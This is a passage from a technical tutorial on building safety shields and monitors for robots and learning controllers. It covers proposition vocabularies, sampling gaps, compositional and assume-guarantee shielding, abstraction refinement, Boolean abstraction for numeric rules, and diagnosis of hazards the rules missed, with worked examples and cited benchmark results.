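If a single threshold is too crude, a designer can add more, for example to distinguish *far*, *near* and *touching*. This adds few labels, because k thresholds divide a quantity into only k + 1 bands. But with thresholds at 0.5 m and 1 m, distances of 0.52 m and 0.98 m still have the same label.

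Formulas in signal temporal logic, which Chen and colleagues use for robot tasks with deadlines, compare measured quantities with constants. Each run receives a numerical margin as well as a true-or-false verdict. For "always (distance > 0.5 m)", the margin is the smallest distance during the run minus 0.5 m. It is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if the run violates it. The margin of "p and q" is the smaller of the margins of p and q, the margin of "p or q" is the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

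Suppose one robot passes a person at distances of 2.0, 1.2, 0.52 and 0.9 m, and another at 2.0, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.5 m. Both satisfy the rule, with margins of 0.02 m and 0.9 m. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 0.05 m, the first robot may have broken the rule. For this simple rule, the margins also show the effect of changing the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 m to 0.6 m lowers both margins by 0.1 m, so the first run would fail.

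The designer still has to choose the threshold, and the margins of different quantities are hard to compare. If a run keeps 0.4 m from the person and 3 °C below the temperature limit, the combined margin is the smaller number, 0.4, from the distance. If distance is measured in centimetres instead, its margin becomes 40 and the combined margin becomes 3, from the temperature. The designer therefore has to decide how many degrees to treat as equivalent to a metre. A proposition like *holding* has no natural margin.

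A numeric margin is most useful to a monitor or a planner, which can calculate it for one run at a time. A shield based on a finite game needs continuous quantities divided into cells whether or not it uses a margin. To guarantee a margin of 0.1 m, the shield's designer can raise the threshold by 0.1 m.

### Dangers between two samples

Labels divide time as well as space. If a robot computes a label every 0.2 seconds and moves its gripper at 1 m/s, the gripper travels 0.2 m between labels. If the gripper crosses a candle flame 0.1 m wide, it is in the flame for 0.1 seconds, so there is a 50% chance that no label records it. The automaton then reads the same labels as if there had been no flame.

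Grid-based shields can also miss collisions between sampling times. Hsu and colleagues point out that guaranteeing safety only at the sampling times is common practice. This assumes that the cells and the time step leave no unchecked space between consecutive positions. A narrow obstacle can violate that assumption, and finer cells do not help if the robot can pass the obstacle within one time step.

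One remedy is to enlarge the forbidden zone. With a sampling interval T and a top speed v, the robot is always within vT/2 of its position at the nearest sample. If the designer extends the zone by vT/2 on every side, a shield that keeps all samples out of the larger zone also keeps the robot out of the real one between samples. This adds 0.1 m on each side for the gripper and the candle. For a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking at 1.5 m/s, the relative speed is 2.5 m/s, so the extra distance is 0.25 m. Sampling twice as often halves the extra distance, but if the shield also decides twice as often, the rounding from the staircase example increases unless the cells are made narrower too.

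Enlarging a zone does not help with events that have no position, such as a force that lasts 5 milliseconds when the gripper strikes a glass. For these, the designer can make the proposition true if the force exceeded the limit at any time since the last label. The sensor then has to measure force more often than the automaton reads labels, and store the highest value. In a simulation, a permanent error state serves the same purpose, because a run that passes through the danger between two decisions still ends in that state.

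## Splitting a vocabulary by rule, by subsystem and by level

Narrower cells, extra thresholds and new propositions all enlarge the model behind a shield. But most rules use only a few propositions, and most parts of a robot affect only a few of them, so designers can often replace one large model with several small ones. The difficulty is making sure the small models together still give the same guarantee as the large one.

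### A separate set of propositions for each rule

Suppose a robot has five rules, each with four propositions of its own. A single monitor for all five needs a table with 1,048,576 rows for every automaton state, while five separate monitors need only 16 rows per state each. The split loses nothing, because no two rules share a proposition.

Separate shields, by contrast, may have no permitted action in common. For example, suppose a delivery cart is in a one-way corridor three cells long, with other carts following so closely that it has to move forward one cell in every step. At the junction after the third cell, it has to turn left onto a wet floor or right into a crowded waiting room. One rule bans the wet floor, and another bans the waiting room.

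| Shield | Turns permitted at the junction |
|---|---|
| for the wet floor | right |
| for the waiting room | left |
| both together | none |

Each shield is correct for its own rule. It finds a turn at the junction that is safe under that rule, so it does not keep the cart out of the corridor. The cart then reaches the junction, where every action breaks at least one rule.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, combine two shields only if every state has at least one action that both permit. With three or more shields, testing each pair is not enough. For example, if there are three actions and each of three shields forbids a different one, any two shields both permit one action, but no action is permitted by all three.

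A joint game for both rules solves the cart's problem. The usual deletion removes the junction in the first round, because both turns end in a violation. It then removes the third, second and first cells of the corridor, one per round, because each leads only to a deleted cell. The joint shield therefore blocks the turn into the corridor while the cart can still wait in the hall.

The designer can also solve the games one after the other, first computing the shield for the wet floor, then deleting the actions it blocks and solving the waiting-room game on what remains. Only the right turn, into the crowd, is left at the junction, so the solver again deletes the actions leading there, back to the entrance, and the result is the same as in the joint game. Both methods need a model with the variables of both rules, and if the rules have memory, their automaton states also multiply, as when ten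 monitors are combined into one.

Ranking the rules by priority takes less work. If avoiding the crowd ranks higher, the cart turns left whenever the shields have no action in common. The cart always has an action to take, but only the top-ranked rule keeps its guarantee.

Separate shields are enough if the robot has a fallback action that every shield permits in every state the robot can enter. For many robots, this action is stopping. The mug robot cannot rely on stopping, because a person might walk up to the open mug, but it can always set the mug down. A new rule such as "never leave a mug where a child can reach it" can forbid that action, so designers have to recheck the fallback whenever they add a rule.

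### What the base guarantees to the arm

The cart's shields failed because neither took account of the actions that the other would block. In assume-guarantee reasoning, designers state such dependencies explicitly. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that part M guarantees G in any system where the assumption A holds. The simplest proof rule for two parts has two premises:

- ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: M₁ satisfies the safety rule P as long as A holds.
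- ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: M₂ ensures A without assuming anything.

If both are true, M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. The assumption A can use only propositions that describe what passes between the two parts.

Suppose the mug robot's base and arm have separate controllers, which now both act in every step. The base's model has 625 states, one for each pair of positions. The arm's model has 24 states, which combine the eight states of the gripper and mug with three distance bands: *near*, two cells away, and farther. The arm needs only two facts about the floor, *near* and *within_two*.

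Without a guarantee from the base, the arm's shield has to forbid picking up an open hot mug anywhere. When the person is three cells away, the base can roll one cell closer while the person steps one cell closer, so *near* can become true although *within_two* was false a moment earlier. The arm's model does not distinguish three cells from four, so the shield cannot forbid the pickup only at three cells. The base can help by guaranteeing "always (if not within_two, then next not near)". To keep this guarantee, the base's shield has to block every roll that brings it from three cells away to two.

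| Distance proposition the arm reads | Guarantee from the base | Where the arm may keep holding an open hot mug | Position pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *within_two* | none | nowhere | 0 |
| *within_two* | no roll from three cells away to two | at least three cells away | 264 |
| *within_three* | none | four cells away | 96 |

The guarantee also has a drawback, because the base has no information about what the arm is holding. The base blocks the approach in all 168 × 8 = 1,344 states in which the person is three cells away. In 1,176 of them the arm is not holding an open hot mug, so the roll would be harmless if the arm stayed still. As a result, the robot could deliver a drink only after the person had come closer.

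The last row avoids this drawback by sharing *within_three* instead. The distance shrinks by at most two cells per step, so an arm that reads this proposition needs no guarantee, but it has to close the mug sooner. A single model with all 5,000 states could permit both the harmless approaches and an open mug at three cells.

### A platoon of ten cars

Brorholt and colleagues' main example is a line of cars with automatic cruise control. Every second, each car except the front one chooses whether to speed up, slow down or keep its speed. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. All gaps must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

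Giving each car a shield for the gap in front of it works only for the last car, because any other car might be hit from behind. In the model, a crash stops both cars, and a stopped car can no longer control the gap ahead. Letting the car observe the gap behind it does not help, because it still cannot prevent the crash.

The last car's shield provides the missing guarantee that it never hits the car in front, and that car's shield can then rely on this. The same step repeats up the line, and each game has only three variables: the two cars' speeds and the distance between them. If speed takes 16 values and distance 200, one car's game has 16 × 16 × 200 = 51,200 states. A single game for ten cars would have about 5.6 × 10³² states. Brorholt and colleagues report that splitting cut computation time in their case studies from hours to seconds, and that the cars do not need to communicate while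 driving.

The order of the cars prevents circular arguments. Suppose two robots each guarantee to stay out of a doorway as long as the other stays out. If both drive in at once, they collide, although neither has broken its guarantee.

The designer also has to supply the guarantees. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by searching over sets of local rules that together imply the global one. The robots then learn which certified set lets them earn a high reward.

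### Starting with few shared symbols

A designer can pick the mug robot's shared propositions by hand. In *Refining Interface Alphabets for Compositional Verification* (2007), Gheorghiu, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu automated this choice for checking finished systems. Their automata read actions instead of propositions, and the interface alphabet is the set of shared actions that may appear in an assumption.

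In their example, two clients share a resource that a server manages. Each client has four actions in common with the server: *request*, *grant*, *deny* and *cancel*. The rule is that the two clients must never hold the resource at the same time. With all eight actions, the assumption about the server needs an automaton with eight states. With only the *grant* and *cancel* actions, it needs three. The algorithm searches for such a smaller alphabet:

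1. Start with a few shared actions, such as those that occur in the rule.
2. Learn an assumption over these actions that makes the clients safe, then check whether the server satisfies it. If so, the rule holds.
3. Otherwise, take the server's failing run and replay it against the clients with all shared actions visible. If the rule still fails, the violation is real.
4. If it does not, the failure is spurious. Add actions on which the two runs differ and return to step 2.

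Suppose the alphabet lacks *cancel* for client 2. The server grants the resource to client 2, client 2 cancels, and the server then grants it to client 1. With the cancellation left out, the run has two grants in a row and looks like a violation. The replay shows that the run is harmless, and the comparison can identify *cancel* as the missing action.

Every return to step 2 adds at least one action, so the algorithm stops after at most as many rounds as there are shared actions. Gheorghiu and colleagues proved that its final answer is correct whatever alphabet it starts with, so a poor choice only makes the algorithm slower.

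One of their tests used a model of flight software for the Mars Exploration Rovers, with several users competing for resources. The table compares it with checking the whole system at once:

| Users | Whole system | Split, with a growing alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 s | 1.9 s |
| 3 | 0.1 s | 3.6 s |
| 4 | 1.5 s | 9.6 s |
| 5 | 28 s | 24 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 94 s |

For small systems, splitting is much slower than checking the whole system because the algorithm has to learn the assumptions. Here it is faster only with five or more users. In a model of a petrol station, the whole-system check was faster even at the largest size tested, taking 0.8 seconds compared with 50 seconds for the split check.

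The method can also add irrelevant actions. In a model of a graphical interface, the algorithm added the actions of several components that had no influence on the rule, because those actions appeared in the failing runs. In one version, the assumption grew to 114 states. When Gheorghiu and colleagues removed the irrelevant components first, the largest assumption had 13 states. Applying relevance reduction before splitting therefore helps.

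### Dividing a map between shields

A robot that cannot observe its exact position makes the case for splitting stronger. Its shield has to track the set of states that the robot could be in, and a model with S states has up to 2^S − 1 such sets. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the model into parts and compute a shield for each:

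1. Choose the parts so that every state belongs to at least one.
2. Add to each part all the states that the robot can reach from it in one step. Treat these extra states as end points where the robot stays.
3. Include every possible starting state of the full model among the starting states of each part that contains it.
4. Compute the shields, in parallel if possible. Each one tracks where the robot could be within its own part.
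5. At run time, permit only actions that all the shields permit.

One test used a maze with traps, in which the robot could detect only whether it was in a trap, at the exit or neither. Dividing an 8 by 8 maze into quarters reduced the model from 65 states to 37 per part. This lowered the maximum number of sets of states from about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ to 1.4 × 10¹¹ per part.

| Task | States in the full model | One shield | Split shields |
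|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 6 by 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Maze, 10 by 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Maze, 20 by 20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Evading a faster robot, 8 by 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercepting a robot, 16 by 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

Carr and colleagues say that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than a single shield can, but the difference is smaller in the sizes they published. The largest model of known size that only the split shields handled has about five times as many states as the largest that a single shield handled. One task was larger still, but its size is unknown because building the full model timed out.

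Learning programs under split shields never broke a safety rule in the tests. They succeeded in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for programs under a single shield, and both groups reached 95% after training. The team chose the divisions by hand but suggests that a program could instead look for parts of the model with few connections between them.

The cart's problem can return at the borders between parts. Carr and colleagues prove that no action permitted by all the shields leads to a forbidden state, but not that such an action always exists. The end points in step 2 count as safe unless they are forbidden. If the hall and the corridor belong to different parts, the hall's shield permits the cart to enter the corridor because the first cell is harmless. The corridor's shield then has no safe action to permit. A designer can prevent this by forbidding every border state from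 which the cart cannot stay safe in the neighbouring part, recomputing the shields, and repeating both steps until no more border states change.

### Rooms above regions above cells

In the maze, Carr and colleagues also use a graph that records which quarters connect directly. From the top left, the robot can enter the top right or the bottom left, but not the bottom right. The graph gives each quarter a local goal, such as leaving in the direction of the quarter that contains the exit. It is a coarse level above the detailed models.

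The vocabulary for a larger building can have more levels. Suppose a hospital floor has 10 rooms, each with four regions of 100 cells. A single model of a robot and a person has 4,000 × 4,000 = 16 million position pairs. With three levels, there are 100 pairs of rooms, 10 × 16 = 160 pairs of regions within the same room, and 40 × 10,000 = 400,000 pairs of cells within the same region. The total is 400,260, about one fortieth as many. This reduction is possible only if exact positions matter only when the robot and the person are in the same region, and the models also need some extra cells along the borders.

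As with grid cells, calling a coarse state safe is valid at the detailed level only if every detailed state inside it is safe. Brorholt and colleagues use the term "restricted projection" for a method that keeps only such coarse states. An ordinary projection keeps a coarse state if at least one detailed state inside it is safe.

Suppose a robot with an open hot mug is in one room and a person is in another, each room has 25 cells, and a doorway joins them. If the two can be near each other only when they stand in the cells on either side of the doorway, 624 of the 625 position pairs are harmless, but the restricted projection still has to drop the whole coarse state. Making each doorway cell its own region solves this by splitting the coarse state into four, of which only the one with both at the doorway is dangerous. Alternatively, the designer can leave such cases to a finer model instead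 of banning them, as Hsu and colleagues do with their layers of grid cells.

Coarse actions need a similar condition. For a room-level shield to treat "go from the kitchen to the lab" as safe,

- the robot must have a safe way to carry out the action from every cell of the kitchen where it might start, and
- the room-level model must list every place where the action can end.

The first condition covers the journey between rooms. The room-level labels jump from the kitchen to the lab and do not record whether the robot passes someone in the hallway with an open mug, so the detailed shield has to guarantee safety on that part of the route. The second condition matters when, for example, the lab door is locked and the robot has to wait in the hallway. If the room-level model lists the lab as the only outcome, its shield has no action defined for a robot in the hallway.

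### Rules about properties instead of named objects

Coarser descriptions also help with objects. A kitchen rule about raw food doesn't need to name chicken, beef and fish separately if the vocabulary has the property *raw*. In *SAFEMANIP*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built ManipVerse, a catalogue of such properties for evaluating robot arms in simulated kitchens. It covers 262 entities: 220 object categories and 42 classes of fixtures, such as microwaves. The catalogue has 60 properties and 1,569 entity-property pairs, or about six properties per entity on average.

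The team took some properties from the simulator's own data and derived others from fixed rules, such as "uncooked meat is raw". They added the rest with the help of a language model and checked the suggestions. The catalogue describes each entity by its kind, its hazards, what a robot can do with it and its role in a task.

Consider the rule "no raw food may touch ready-to-eat food":

always not (touching(x, y) and raw(x) and ready_to_eat(y)), for all objects x and y

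If r categories are raw and e are ready to eat, this rule replaces r × e rules about named categories. With 20 raw and 50 ready-to-eat categories, the property version needs one rule and 70 associations instead of 1,000 named rules. Adding another raw food takes one more association instead of 50 more named rules. If each of the 220 categories had exactly one of the two properties, the rule could replace up to 110 × 110 = 12,100 named rules. Another rule in the benchmark bans running heated appliances with contents that are not cookable, which could cover up to 42 × 220 = 9,240 fixture-object pairs.

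Properties shorten the rules but do not always shrink the shield's model. A monitor can combine all contacts in a scene into one proposition, "some raw item is touching some ready-to-eat item", and use a two-state automaton. A shield still has to predict which objects the arm could bring together, so its model must include the objects' positions.

Some hazards also spread during a run. Raw meat can contaminate a cutting board, which can then contaminate a plate, even though the meat never touches the plate. Huang and colleagues handle this by tracking contamination from one contact to the next. If each object were named separately, ten possible boards or trays in between would turn the 1,000 pairs into 10,000 three-step chains.

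### When a property is wrong or missing

Properties are convenient, but they make mistakes more serious. Forgetting one of the 1,000 named rules may let the robot bring one pair of foods together, whereas forgetting to mark chicken as *raw* removes all 50 bans on chicken touching ready-to-eat food and stops every other rule that uses *raw* from applying to chicken. Marking cooked ham as *raw* by mistake blocks 50 harmless contacts. A wrong derivation rule can repeat such errors across a whole group of foods. However, correcting a property also repairs every rule that relies on it.

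A missing property is hard to notice because a rule that depends on it never applies. Huang and colleagues also ran their monitors in a second simulator, LIBERO, where no object has the property *raw*. The contamination rule was therefore never triggered there and showed no violations, and the same was true of five other rules. To avoid counting this as safe behaviour, the team divides each rule's violations by the number of times it was triggered, and gives an untriggered rule no score. This reveals a property that is missing everywhere, but it would miss one untagged chicken in a kitchen of correctly tagged raw food, because the other items would still trigger the rule.

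The missing fact can also be the one that ends a restriction. Once the robot has touched raw food, the benchmark's contamination rule forbids it to touch clean items until it has sanitised its gripper. The main simulator has no cleaning action, so *sanitized* is always false and the ban lasts until the end of the run.

A reviewer can find wrong properties by reading the catalogue's 1,569 associations, but finding missing ones requires checking the other 262 × 60 − 1,569 = 14,151 combinations of an entity and a property, most of which are rightly absent. For an unclassified food, a cautious default is to assume it is both *raw* and *ready_to_eat*, which keeps it away from both groups until someone classifies it.

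Even a correct catalogue of categories cannot record what has happened to a particular object. If *raw* belongs to chicken in general, a piece still counts as raw under the rule after the robot has roasted it. The designer then needs a proposition for that piece, such as cooked(chicken1), or an automaton whose state records the roasting.

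## Adding propositions automatically while a shield is being built

A designer often notices that a proposition like cooked(chicken1) is missing because the shield blocks a task that should be harmless. With a detailed model of the robot, a program can trace such a conflict to cases that the current propositions don't distinguish, and add a proposition that separates them. Gheorghiu and colleagues did this in their search for shared actions, but they were checking finished systems. To build a shield, the program has to solve a game in every round of this process.

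### From failing runs to winning strategies

The method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, comes from hardware and software verification. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues described it in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), following work by Kurshan that added whole variables to a model when a counterexample was spurious. In their small example, an abstraction of a traffic light merges green and yellow into a single state, *go*. It looks as if the light might never turn red again, because the abstraction has a run that stays in *go* forever, which the real light does not have.

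The program finds the point where the abstract run stops matching any real one and splits the abstract state there. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest sufficient split is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case, so their program uses a fast method that may split more than necessary. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 350 variables, which two other checkers could not handle, the program simplified 144 of the variables and found a subtle error after three refinements.

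Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar (2003) extended the method to games in *Counterexample-guided Control*. In a game, one failing run proves little, because the robot could have acted differently. The counterexample therefore has to be a strategy for the environment that has an answer to every action of the robot. Dahrendorf (2008), in *Summary*, a seminar handout on that paper, gives the steps for safety rules:

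1. Group the full states into a few abstract states. In each one, the robot may use only the actions available in every full state of the group, while the environment may make any move available in at least one.
2. Solve the abstract game. If the robot's player wins, stop, because the strategy also works in the detailed model.
3. Otherwise, write the environment's winning strategy as a tree that covers every action the robot could take.
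4. Work from the leaves back to the root. At each node, keep only the full states from which the environment can really force a violation.
5. If any full state is left at the root, the counterexample is genuine and no shield exists. If none is left, it is spurious.
6. Split the abstract states in the tree so that the full states kept in step 4 are separate from the others, and return to step 2.

Step 1 assumes the worst case in every group, so a coarse grouping can make the shield too restrictive but not unsafe. If the detailed model is finite, the loop always ends, because each refinement splits at least one group. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) addresses the choice of abstraction in games that also involve chance.

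### Handing over a cold mug

Suppose the mug robot is next to a person who is standing still, waiting for a drink. Its gripper is empty, and an open mug of cold water is within reach. The robot completes the task if it is holding the mug at the next moment. The dangerous states are still the 169 in which the robot is holding an open hot mug near the person, but the program starts with only the propositions *holding* and *near*.

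In the first round, the four possible labels serve as the abstract states. The robot has to grasp the mug, which leads to the label {holding, near}. Some full states with this label are dangerous, so the program counts the whole label as a violation. If the robot does not grasp the mug, it fails the task, so the opponent wins either way.

The program then checks the opponent's win against the detailed model. The win requires the grasped mug to be open and hot, but the mug contains cold water and nothing in the model can heat it, so the counterexample is spurious.

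The program works backwards from the danger to find which proposition to add. A grasp leads to a dangerous state only if the mug is already open and hot. In the robot's actual starting state, the mug is open but not hot. Adding *lid_off* would not distinguish the two cases, so the program adds *hot*.

The second round has eight labels, and {holding, near} now covers only cold drinks. The grasp is safe, the robot's player wins, and the program stops with a shield. This shield still bans closed mugs of hot tea near the person, although they are harmless. The program never adds *lid_off* because it refines the vocabulary only when the opponent wins.

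Other tasks lead to other vocabularies, even from the same starting point:

| Mugs the robot must be able to hand over | Propositions added | What the shield bans near the person |
|---|---|---|
| open and cold | *hot* | holding any hot mug |
| closed and hot | *lid_off* | holding any open mug |
| both of these | *hot* and *lid_off* | holding an open hot mug |
| open and hot | none | no shield exists |

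In the last row, the opponent also wins in the detailed model, so no proposition can resolve the conflict. The designer has to change the task or the rule.

This version of the loop omits one rule from the version Dahrendorf describes, which is that no abstract state may contain both violations and other states. That rule would defeat the purpose here because it makes "this state is dangerous" a proposition from the start, and the robot would need to sense all four facts to tell whether it was true. The loop also adds propositions without checking whether the robot can measure them. If the robot has no thermometer, the designer should remove *hot* from the candidates before the program starts.

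### Numeric conditions that the rule does not mention

In the mug example, *hot* was already a variable with two values. When a variable is a number, the program has to work out the condition itself. Maderbacher and Bloem (2021) show how to do this in *Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories Using Abstraction Refinement*. In one of their examples, a controller has to keep a whole number x at 0 or more and below 100. At each step, the environment picks a number i from 0 to 4, and the controller either adds i to x or subtracts it.

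The rule mentions only the limits on x and i. These conditions all stay true until the rule is broken, so the label doesn't change before then and the controller cannot detect when subtracting i would take x below 0. A correct controller subtracts when x − i is at least 0 and otherwise adds. That condition is not in the rule, and Maderbacher and Bloem note that every correct controller needs some new condition.

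Their method replaces each numeric condition with a proposition and lets the opponent choose whether it is true. This gives the opponent too much freedom, which the program takes away in stages. In a smaller example, x has to stay from 0 to 9, and the controller either subtracts 1 or adds i. The opponent wins five times before a controller exists:

| Round | What happens in the opponent's win | Is it possible? | What the program adds |
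|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x is below 0 and at least 10 at the same moment | no | x is at least 0 or below 10 |
| 2 | subtracting 1 takes x from below 10 to 10 or more | no | subtracting keeps x below 10 |
| 3 | adding i takes x from 0 or more to below 0 | no | adding keeps x at 0 or more |
| 4 | subtracting 1 takes x from 0 or more to below 0 | only from x = 0 | the predicate x ≥ 1, and the fact that subtracting is then safe |
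| 5 | adding i takes x from 0 to 10 or more | no | adding is safe when x = 0 |

Only round 4 adds a new predicate. The other rounds add facts about how existing propositions depend on each other and on the controller's choices. To find the new predicate, the program computes the weakest precondition, which is the most general condition on the current state that guarantees a given result after the update. For "x is at least 0 after subtracting 1", that condition is x ≥ 1. The final controller subtracts 1 if x ≥ 1 and otherwise adds i.

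The range of the numbers hardly affects the running time. Maderbacher and Bloem tested a harder version of the first example, in which a controller that switches between adding and subtracting has to keep to its new choice for a set number of steps:

| Steps | Highest x | Highest i | New predicates | Refinements | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 s |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1.3 s |
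| 2 | 100,000 | 50 | 2 | 5 | 1.3 s |
| 3 | 100 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 2.9 s |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 4 | 9 | 3.0 s |

For the last row, a grid with one cell for each value would need about a million cells, whereas four new predicates were enough. After four refinements and 31 seconds, the method also found a controller that keeps the water levels in two connected tanks within limits.

The program is much slower on rules that involve more conditions or variables. Building a lift controller that has to keep visiting every floor took 3.1 seconds for three floors and 185 seconds for ten, although the program needed no new predicates. Building a controller that sorts numbers by swapping neighbours took under 4 seconds for three numbers and almost 19 minutes for four. With five numbers, the program had not finished after 13 hours. Both tasks require the controller to reach a goal, which most shields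 don't have to do.

### Why the loop may never end

When variables can hold unbounded numbers, no method can always decide whether a controller exists. Maderbacher and Bloem proved this with rules that make three whole-number variables simulate a simple computer. One variable holds the position in the program, and the other two are counters. The rules have a controller exactly when the simulated program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. Their proof uses a rule that the program must reach its end, which is not a safety rule. Restricting the method to safety rules would not help, because "the program never reaches its end" is a safety rule, and no algorithm can always decide whether a controller can satisfy it.

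The loop can also run forever on easy problems. Suppose x starts at 0 or more, the controller can add or subtract 1, and x must eventually fall below 0. Subtracting 1 every time works, but the program keeps adding new propositions (x ≥ 1, x ≥ 2, and so on) without end, because the number of steps needed has no upper limit.

Proving that no controller exists is harder still, because the program checks each transition of the opponent's strategy separately. It may reject a winning strategy and keep refining because a transition looks impossible for some value of x, even though x never has that value at that point in the game. This cannot produce an unsafe controller, but it can delay the answer.

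Because a robot's positions and speeds are bounded, rounding them gives a finite model, and a loop that splits groups of states in a finite model must end. The loop may still take far too long, so a designer needs a time limit. If the program reaches that limit, the designer has neither a shield nor a proof that none exists.

### Working out the combinations in advance

Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023), in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories*, avoid the loop. Before solving any game, their program computes which combinations of numeric conditions the controller can bring about after each possible move by the environment.

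In their example, the environment picks a whole number x at each moment and the controller answers with a whole number y. If x is below 2, y has to be greater than 1 at the next moment. If x is 2 or more, y has to be less than x immediately. The environment has infinitely many moves, but they fall into three cases:

| The environment's x | What the controller can make true |
|---|---|
| below 2 | at most one of "y > 1" and "y < x" |
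| exactly 2 | exactly one of them |
| above 2 | at least one of them |

An ordinary game with one proposition for each case can now replace the numeric game. The environment wins it by choosing a number below 2 and then 2. At the second step, the controller must satisfy both conditions but can satisfy only one. If y may be a fraction, the controller wins by always choosing 1.5. The program therefore has to take into account what kind of numbers the conditions use.

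The new game has a controller if and only if the original rule does, but finding the replacement takes a lot of computation. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ combinations, and a simple search has to test every set of combinations that the controller might have available. For three conditions, that is 2⁸ = 256 sets, and for five it is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Rodríguez and Sánchez also give a faster search that uses each result to rule out many other sets.

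Their method always finishes for common kinds of arithmetic, including whole numbers with addition. This does not contradict the undecidability proof, because their rules are less expressive. A condition can compare only numbers from the same moment, so a rule cannot say that the next x equals the present x plus 1. This is a serious restriction for a moving robot, because the opponent can move it anywhere between two moments unless the designer adds assumptions such as "if x < 2, then next x < 3". Maderbacher and Bloem's method allows rules that describe the motion directly, but it is not guaranteed to produce an answer.

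A shield also has to turn the solution back into numbers. *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, 2024) describes a controller that does this in three parts. At each step, the first part finds the case that the measured numbers belong to, the second chooses a combination of conditions, and the third calculates an output that makes the combination true. Designers can ask for a particular kind of output, such as the smallest safe value. The method builds all three parts in advance, so the robot need not run a slow general-purpose solver while it moves.

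Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) say that Boolean abstraction made it possible to build shields that read and correct numeric values, and they list several from 2024 and 2025. Their paper, *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, is about specifications for which no such shield exists.

### Explaining why no shield exists

If the environment can always force a violation, a program can construct the environment's winning strategy as an automaton, but the automaton may be too large for a designer to understand. Rodríguez and colleagues instead look for the shortest way for the environment to win, trying one step, then two, and so on up to a limit. They distinguish two kinds of explanation.

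An unconditional explanation is a fixed list of environment moves that leads to a violation whatever the controller does. In the example with x and y, it is "1, then 2". In a conditional explanation, each of the environment's moves can depend on how the controller has responded so far. The explanation for the mug robot that can neither close the mug nor put it down is conditional, because the person chases the robot into a corner by choosing each step based on where it has just rolled.

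One example has both kinds of explanation, a fixed list and a conditional strategy. The fixed list takes four moments, while the conditional strategy takes two but is harder to follow. Some specifications without a shield have no fixed list, so failing to find one doesn't prove that a shield exists. Every safety specification without a shield does have a conditional explanation of some length.

They illustrate both kinds of explanation with a drone that has to avoid obstacles in the wind. In the unconditional explanation, the wind pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does, so the wind in the model may be too strong. In the conditional one, the drone recovers from a first gust but crashes when a stronger gust comes from the opposite direction. From this the designer can see that the model lets the wind reverse from one step to the next, which is unrealistic. Limiting how fast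 the wind can turn may make a shield possible, but the shield's guarantee then holds only if real wind stays within that limit.

The team measured the running time on two versions of each of eight specifications, mostly from industry. Computing the Boolean abstraction took 3 to 7 seconds, and searching for fixed lists of up to 100 steps then took 8 to 14 seconds. The conditional search was much slower, even with a limit of ten steps, taking 6 to 10 minutes in 13 of the 16 cases and about an hour or more in the others. With a limit of 20 steps, it finished in only half the cases. If a robot decides every 0.2 seconds, ten steps cover two seconds of movement, and many chains of events that lead to an accident take longer.

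### What the detailed model leaves out

Both the refinement loop and Boolean abstraction take the definition of danger as given. Suppose the mug of cold water has a sharp, cracked rim, but the model has no variable for cracks and no state in which the person gets cut. The opponent cannot win by cutting the person, so the loop has no counterexample from which to derive *cracked*. It stops after the second round with the same shield as before, regardless of how much computing time is available.

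A gap in the model can also make a real counterexample look spurious. The program rejected the opponent's first win as spurious because nothing in the model could heat the water. If a person can top up the mug from a kettle while the robot is holding it, that win was a real danger. The shield lets the robot hold the open mug next to the person, and the violation has already happened by the time *hot* becomes true. The designer would have to learn about the kettle from somewhere else, such as the hazard analysis or an accident.

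## Changing the vocabulary after a danger the rules missed

Suppose the mug robot brings someone a closed mug of hot tea, but the lid is loose, and tea leaks out and scalds the person's hand. The monitor reported nothing and the shield blocked nothing. The designers need to find out why before they add a proposition, because a missing proposition is one of several possible causes.

### Finding out why there was no alarm

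| Cause | Evidence in the records | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| wrong sensor reading | video shows that a proposition was true when the label omitted it | the sensor, or the program that computes the proposition |
| sampling too slow | faster sensor data show the danger between two labels | the sampling rate, or a proposition that remembers peaks |
| wrong motion model | a step that the shield's model excludes | the model |
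| missing proposition | a harmless run with the same labels | the vocabulary |
| wrong rule | the labels do show the danger, but the automaton accepts them | the rule |

A monitor does not need a motion model, so it can still detect violations when the model is wrong. When a person tops up the mug from a kettle, the shield fails to prevent the violation, but the monitor reports it.

The designers need a written definition of each proposition to tell a wrong reading from a missing proposition. If *lid_off* means "there is no lid on the mug", it was correctly false during the delivery. If it means "liquid can get out", the sensor was wrong and the vocabulary may be fine.

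Engineers can test for a missing proposition by searching the logs for a harmless run with the same label sequence as the incident. If one exists, no rule over the current vocabulary can distinguish the two runs, for the same reason that no rule could work without *lid_off*. Such runs are easy to find here, because every earlier delivery of closed hot tea had the same labels.

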